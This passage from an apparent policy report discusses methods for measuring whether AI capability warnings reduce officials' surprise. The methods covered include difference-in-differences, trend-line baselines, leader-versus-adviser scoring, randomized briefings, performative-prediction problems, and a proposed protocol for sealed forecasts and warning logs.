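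Trump's June order may help with models that companies plan to release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. But the scheme is voluntary, and because the 30 days count back from a release, the period never starts if a company keeps a model to itself. The company can still consult the government while developing the model.

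Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could supply the missing dates. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

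These evaluators could record what a model was able to do on a given day, before anyone outside the company could react. Unlike bank examiners, however, they do not work for the regulator. A minister's lead time would begin only when an evaluator or the company passed the finding on, and a redaction or delay could shorten it considerably.

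## Comparing warned with unwarned decision makers

Dated records can show when a warning about Claude Mythos Preview arrived, but not what its recipients would have expected without it. To estimate that, evaluators need a comparison, which could be the same government in an earlier year, officials who had no early access to a model, a simple trend line, a leader's own advisers, or a randomly chosen control group.

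### The same government before and after

The simplest design compares a government's surprise before and after it founded a testing institute. For Britain, this would mean comparing officials' surprise at ChatGPT and GPT-4 with their surprise at Mythos Preview. This works only if nothing else changed officials' expectations in between, but by 2026 ministers had been familiar with chatbots for more than three years, which could also have made them less surprised.

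Governments also tend to found institutes just after a shock, which biases the comparison. Towns that install speed cameras after an unusually bad year often see fewer accidents the next year even if the cameras do nothing, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more typical one. Similarly, if 2023 was an unusually surprising year for a government, its next surprise would probably have been smaller even without an institute.

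The institutes have changed too. America's is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. That could bring warnings to the president's staff sooner, but could also make the officials reluctant to send unwelcome ones. An evaluator who treated the years since the institute's founding as a single "after" period would be averaging over different arrangements.

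### Adding a second government

Comparing a government that founded an institute with one that didn't can help separate the institute's effect from the general spread of knowledge about AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose officials in two countries gave probabilities for the same AI questions before and after one of the countries, Country A, opened an institute. The numbers below are invented.

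| Average surprise, in bits | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (opened an institute) | 4.6 | 2.1 | −2.5 |
| Country B (no institute) | 4.0 | 2.7 | −1.3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1.2 |

Surprise fell by 2.5 bits in Country A and by 1.3 bits in Country B, which had no institute, so the estimated effect of Country A's institute is the difference, 1.2 bits. This means Country A's officials typically gave the actual outcomes about 2.3 times the probability they would have given without the institute. An evaluator who looked only at Country A would have estimated the effect at 2.5 bits, and one who compared the two countries only afterwards would have estimated it at 0.6 bits.

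The method assumes that, without the institute, surprise in Country A would have fallen by as many bits as in Country B. If it had fallen by the same percentage instead, it would have dropped to 3.1 bits, and the institute's effect would be 1.0 bits. Evaluators usually check the assumption by seeing whether surprise changed by similar amounts in both countries in earlier periods, but no government has records of its past surprise about AI. A country that opens an institute may also have a leader with a strong interest in AI, who would have learned more even without the institute.

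Spillovers cause the opposite error. Britain's AISI publishes many of its results, so officials anywhere can read them. If Country B's officials owed 0.5 bits of their improvement to Country A's institute, the institute's true effect at home would be 1.7 bits. An institute that warned the whole world equally well would seem to have had no effect.

### Officials with early access

Some officials knew about Mythos Preview before its announcement and others did not. Comparing the two groups is fair only if they would otherwise have had similar expectations, and Anthropic did not choose recipients at random. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, puts the number of organisations in Project Glasswing at about 50, and knew of no European company or government among them. (AISI had tested the model separately.) Comparing members with non-members would therefore also compare American organisations with European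 ones, and probably people who follow hacking closely with people who don't.

Early access can also make a surprise come sooner without making it smaller. An official who seemed calm on 7 April may have been just as surprised at an earlier briefing as everyone else was that day. The briefing would then have given the official more lead time without improving their foresight.

A better test would measure whether early access to one model helps officials anticipate the next one. In May, evaluators could have asked warned and unwarned officials for the probability that an AI system would break into a real company's network by August, then scored their answers after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July.

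The warned and unwarned groups would be more alike if a cutoff determined who received warnings. If a regulator briefed only banks above a certain size, evaluators could compare banks just above the cutoff with those just below it. But few banks would be close to the cutoff, and their security staff probably talk to each other.

### A trend line as the unwarned official

Evaluators can also compare a decision maker's forecasts with those of a rule that extends the past trend, so they don't need to find unwarned people. The rule predicts only a single number, so evaluators have to add a margin of error based on its past errors. Suppose the trend points to a score of 50% on some test at the end of the year, and its past errors had a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a score above 70% is 2.3%, which is 5.5 bits of surprise if it happens.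 A minister who had given that outcome a 10% chance would be surprised by only 3.3 bits.

This design takes few resources, but its results depend heavily on which line the evaluator picks, and AISI alone had two in early 2026. Errors in AI forecasts probably don't follow a normal distribution, since large jumps are more common than a normal distribution implies.

A deeper problem is that the trend line is itself an early-warning effort, because somebody has to collect the data behind it. A minister who predicts much less accurately than the line either never saw the data or didn't believe it. One who matches it has learned what the trackers knew, though perhaps from a newspaper. The comparison therefore tests whether the information reached the minister, but can't show what the minister would have believed if nobody had collected it.

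### Leaders compared with their advisers

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, propose judging leaders by "relative foresight", or how well they anticipate the consequences of their choices compared with others who had similar information. They argue that we can't objectively say what probability a rational president should have given to a unique event, but we can check whether the president's estimate was closer to the outcome than the advisers' were.

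Their best example is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. American intelligence had linked a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to al-Qaeda but had no direct evidence that bin Laden lived there. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that he did at 95%, the agency's deputy director at 60%, and a team assigned to be sceptical at about 40%. Most other estimates were around 70% or 80%. President Obama concluded that the odds were fifty-fifty.

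Friedman and Zeckhauser score these estimates with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

| Estimate | Brier score | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| 50% (Obama) | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 1.3 |
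| Average | 0.15 | 0.7 |

Obama's score was 0.10 worse than the average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the six scores, 0.14, puts him 0.74 standard deviations behind the group. This step matters because advisers disagree more on some questions than on others, and without it a leader would look bad simply for facing a divisive question. The raid counts slightly against Obama's foresight because it succeeded and he had been more doubtful than most of his advisers.

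The Afghan surge is the reverse case. In December 2009 Obama sent 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan, a decision now widely seen as a strategic failure. The main military commanders and the secretaries of state and defence supported the plan, while Obama questioned it through months of meetings. His doubts proved right, so the failure is evidence of his foresight, whatever we think of his decision to go ahead. This case has no recorded probabilities, and part of the evidence comes from Obama's memoir. Friedman and Zeckhauser find the memoir credible because it makes his decision look worse. But hindsight bias could have made him remember his doubts as stronger than they were, so the records of the meetings are stronger evidence.

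One or two cases are too few to judge a leader's skill. Suppose a president correctly sees a 75% chance of success each time, while the typical adviser says 50%. The president will look worse in the quarter of cases where the policy fails. Even over 20 such decisions, the president would have the worse total score about one time in ten. Leaders may also give estimates they don't believe. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that Obama might have said fifty-fifty to protect himself in case the raid failed.

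For AI, the bigger difficulty is that relative foresight compares people with similar information, and a warning changes that information. If an institute's briefing improved everyone's forecasts equally, the minister would rank the same among the advisers as before. The method is better suited to studying what happened after a warning. A minister who was far more surprised than the officials who attended the same briefing must have discounted it, and better tests or trend lines would not have helped.

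### Briefings by lot

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. Evaluators would recruit a group of officials, give a randomly chosen half regular briefings on AI capabilities, and ask everyone for probabilities on the same questions. A third party would seal the answers until the outcomes were known. Because the briefings are assigned at random, any other differences between the groups, including in their interest in AI, should be due to chance.

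National security officials are willing to give numerical probabilities. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from about 2,000 officials in over 40 NATO allies and partners. One question was about the chance of a declared ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by a certain date, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). The officials were badly overconfident. Dartmouth reports that only about 60% of the statements they gave a 90% chance were true.

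Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. That is encouraging, but it complicates a trial of AI briefings. Someone who says 90% about things that are true 60% of the time is surprised by 1.4 bits on average, compared with 0.97 bits for someone who says 60%. A briefing that only reminded officials to be less certain could therefore reduce their average surprise by over 0.4 bits without teaching them anything about AI. To rule this out, both groups should get the same training in probability before the trial starts.

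Keeping the briefed and unbriefed groups separate would be hard. Officials in the same department share papers and eat lunch together, so unbriefed officials would learn some of what their colleagues had heard. Briefing some whole departments and not others would reduce this problem, but there are few departments to compare. Few people would accept a trial that withheld an urgent warning about hackers from half a government, so evaluators could vary only who receives routine briefings, or the order in which people receive them.

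### How much a trial could detect

Suppose that 40 officials get briefings and 40 don't, and that individual officials' average surprise has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. With the usual 5% significance test, the smallest true difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × 1.5 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.9 bits

The briefings would have to nearly double the probabilities that officials gave to what happened. A smaller effect, such as raising a typical probability from 10% to 14% (half a bit), could still be worth having, but detecting it would take about 140 officials in each group. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found 111 national security specialists for their survey, including former officials.

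Adding more officials would not solve the other problem, which is that they would all face the same few events. A briefing about hacking may make officials much less surprised by another event like Mythos but no less surprised by a breakthrough in mathematics. Suppose the effect of the briefings varies between events with a standard deviation of one bit, and the trial covers four events. If evaluators wanted to know whether briefings would help with future events, the smallest difference they could detect would be about 1.7 bits. With thousands of officials, it would still be 1.4 bits.

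Evaluators could get more events by asking smaller questions, such as what the best score on a test will be next month. But forecasters already do fairly well on these questions, and ministers have less reason to care about them. Several answers may also depend on the same new model, so they would not be independent.

### Intelligence forecasts

In other fields, researchers have measured both the accuracy of warnings and their effects. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied the unit of the Canadian government that assesses the Middle East and Africa. From March 2005 to December 2011, its 15 analysts added numbers from 0 to 10 to their forecasts in internal drafts. For example, they put a 1 next to a forecast that either of two countries was "very unlikely" to decide to start a war within six months.

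Two outside experts then worked out what had happened. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those forecasts had numbers. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts involved wording or events too unclear for a definite verdict. After these and a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always stated the overall frequency of events. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, whereas those of the best experts in an earlier academic study of political forecasting explained about 20%. The analysts were mainly underconfident, especially on hard or important questions. Treating the unclear outcomes as partly right or wrong raised their Brier score only to 0.090, so excluding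 them doesn't explain the good result.

The follow-up study *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* found no support for the idea that the analysts did well because their topics were easy, which makes that explanation less likely. The study examined 3,622 forecasts and translated phrases such as "likely" into numbers for the 2,013 where this was possible.

However, these studies don't show that Canadian ministers were less surprised. The unit removed the numbers from its finished reports, and nobody recorded what the readers expected. A useful warning needs accurate analysis, but INTCEN's paper on the Arab world was also accurate and had little effect.

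An American study came closer to measuring the effect on readers. It compared the accuracy of intelligence reports with that of an internal prediction market for intelligence analysts. The reports rarely contained numbers, so analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* notes that these estimates closely matched the readers' own forecasts, which casts doubt on whether they reflected the reports. An evaluator who guesses a minister's probability from a speech could likewise substitute their own forecast. But the readers also updated their own forecasts after reading the reports. Asking officials for a probability before and after a briefing would directly measure how much it changed their forecasts.

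### Hurricanes

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, measured the effects of hurricane warnings without asking anyone what they believed. They studied county-level data on all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For each storm, they used 1,000 simulated tracks to reconstruct the official wind forecasts for one to three days ahead, including their uncertainty. They compared these forecasts with the actual wind, the damage, and federal spending on protection and recovery.

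The study was possible because forecasts are imperfect, so counties that suffered the same wind had sometimes received quite different warnings. Officials responded to the forecasts. Counties that expected hurricane-force winds received $36 million more for protection than counties that expected weaker ones. A county whose forecast was 10 metres per second too low suffered $220 million more damage than one that had the same wind and rain but a perfect forecast.

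Congress ordered a programme to improve hurricane forecasts in 2007. Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvements since then have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. The programme's total budget for 2009 to 2019 was about $250 million. The spending records don't show when the protective work took place, so some of it may have come before the forecasts or after the storm. Poorer counties may also have under-reported damage. But the estimated benefit is so large that moderate errors would not bring it below the programme's cost.

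### What AI lacks

| Condition | Canadian intelligence | US hurricanes | AI capability jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many events | 1,514 scored forecasts | 31 storms, each affecting many counties | A handful since 2022 |
| Recorded probabilities | For 84% of unconditional forecasts | For every storm | Often for forecasters, rarely for decision makers |
| Known outcome | Clear for about 80% of numbered forecasts | Wind, rain and damage data | Often disputed |
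| Similar people with different warnings | Not studied | Counties with different forecast errors | Some, but companies chose whom to tell |

The shortage of events is the hardest problem to fix. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a two-year forecasting tournament with 743 participants and 199 events. With more than 150,000 forecasts, the researchers could show that training and teamwork predicted accuracy. AI may never produce 199 separate jumps that matter to a minister.

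Missing probabilities are easier to remedy, since governments could start recording them now. Establishing outcomes is somewhere in between, because some are easier to verify than others. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a year after Anthropic activated its biological safeguards, nobody could say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had needed them.

When events are too few for statistics, careful case studies are the main alternative. Ikani and colleagues based their framework on more than 170 interviews and six crises, from Rwanda in 1994 to the rise of Islamic State in 2014. They accept that the lessons of one case apply mainly to similar threats. A case study can show that a warning never reached a minister, but not how many bits of surprise the average warning removes.

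### Warnings that change what happens

An AI warning can change the event it predicts, whereas a hurricane forecast can change only the damage the storm does. If a company holds back a model because tests show it is dangerous, the attacks the testers feared may never happen, and an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would record a false alarm. Fox credits Anthropic's restraint for the lack of harm from Mythos Preview in the weeks after its announcement. That is plausible, but the lack of harm would also fit the view that the danger was exaggerated.

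Economists have argued since before the Second World War about whether a forecast can stay correct once people react to it. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct forecast can still exist if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast.

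Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 60% if nobody gives a warning, and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the published forecast. A forecast of 40% is then correct, because it lowers the chance by 20 points to 40%. Suppose instead that a company releases its model unless the forecast is above 50%, and that the chance of an attack is 60% with the release and 5% without it. No forecast is then correct, because any forecast above 50% stops the release and lowers the chance to 5%, while any other forecast allows the release and leaves the chance at 60%.

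Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one probability for each possible response. In the example, "60% if the company releases the model and 5% if it doesn't" is correct whatever the company does. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it names. If the warning also leads hospitals to update their software, the 60% will be too high even if the company releases the model.

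Scoring is still difficult because only one of the two probabilities can be checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward honesty in this situation. A tester who wants a good score could exaggerate the danger of release, so that the company withholds the model and nobody can check the exaggeration. Evaluators can reduce this temptation by hiding forecasts from the decision makers, but a hidden forecast can't warn them. Evaluators would therefore need separate forecasts for scoring, from people with no say in the release.

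People can misjudge a projection if they ignore its conditions, as the COVID-19 pandemic shows. According to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Britain and the United States took major national action only after researchers at Imperial College projected millions of deaths without social distancing. After governments acted, fewer people died than in the worst projections. This did not refute those projections, because they described what would happen without action.

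People may also react to a warning by trying to defeat it. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* notes that rebels may move to avoid detection when governments use forecasts to decide where to send troops. Similarly, an AI company could keep a model out of tests that it expects to cause alarm. Questions about capabilities are less vulnerable to this problem than questions about harm, because withholding a model doesn't change what it can do. But answering them still depends on someone testing the model and publishing the result.

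Forecasters have started to ask conditional questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which panel members answered questions about risks under specific scenarios for AI progress and about the probability that a major government would restrict the release of a model. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, so it recorded what the panel expected governments to do just before the ban.

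### A minimal protocol

Governments could start collecting the missing evidence together at little cost. If three each enrolled 100 officials, they would have enough people to detect a half-bit difference in surprise between briefed and unbriefed groups on a given set of events.

The participants should be people who can act on a warning, such as ministers, regulators and central bankers, together with the advisers who brief them, so that evaluators can measure relative foresight. If ministers refuse, their chiefs of staff are the next best choice. The mix of participants matters as well as the number. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that nearly half the respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey had worked for the Defense Department. Evaluators would learn little about health or finance officials from a panel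 like that. The same people should answer each time, and the institute's expert and public panels could answer the same questions for comparison.

Each round needs about ten questions that will resolve within a year. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* reported what foreign policy experts expected by 2035, but nobody can score most of those answers for almost a decade. These examples are invented:

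| Type | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Will METR's longest published time horizon at least double by 30 June? | Shows whether officials know the pace of progress |
| Threshold | Will AISI report by 30 June that a model has solved a simulation no model can solve today? | Covers jumps that matter for a decision |
| Conditional | Will hackers use such a model to shut down a hospital by 31 December if its developer releases it? What if the developer holds it back? | Allows for warnings that change the event |
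| Response | Will a G7 government restrict the release of a model by 30 June? | Records what officials expect of each other |

Some questions should be likely to resolve "no", so that respondents who are always alarmed lose points. Answers should be limited to between 1% and 99%, which caps the surprise on any question at 6.6 bits. The organisers should fix the wording, the source used to resolve each question and the method of analysis before anyone answers.

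Officials would answer every three months, and again within two days of any major warning. A body outside the ministries, such as the national audit office, would hold the answers. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an answer. When a question resolves, that body would publish group averages but keep individual answers sealed for several years, because officials who expect their forecasts to be published soon will give the safest answer. Before the averages come out, participants should say what they remember answering, which would measure their hindsight bias directly.

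The audit office would also keep a log of warnings. Each entry should give the date the company or tracker first had the evidence, the warning's exact wording and any stated probability, everyone who received it, and when each person read or heard it. It should also name the participants who did not receive the warning and explain why. If an institute can brief only a few departments a week, it could draw lots for the order of routine briefings, which would create a fair comparison without leaving anyone out. Urgent warnings would go to everyone at once.

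Secrecy is the main obstacle to a complete log. Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (August 2026) that many details of a new American process for advanced models were still confidential. Auditors with security clearance could keep the full entries and publish only the dates and the number of recipients. Informal warnings would be easy to miss, especially if institute staff report to the White House outside the usual channels. The log should therefore include phone calls and conversations, and the person who gave the warning should write the entry the same day.
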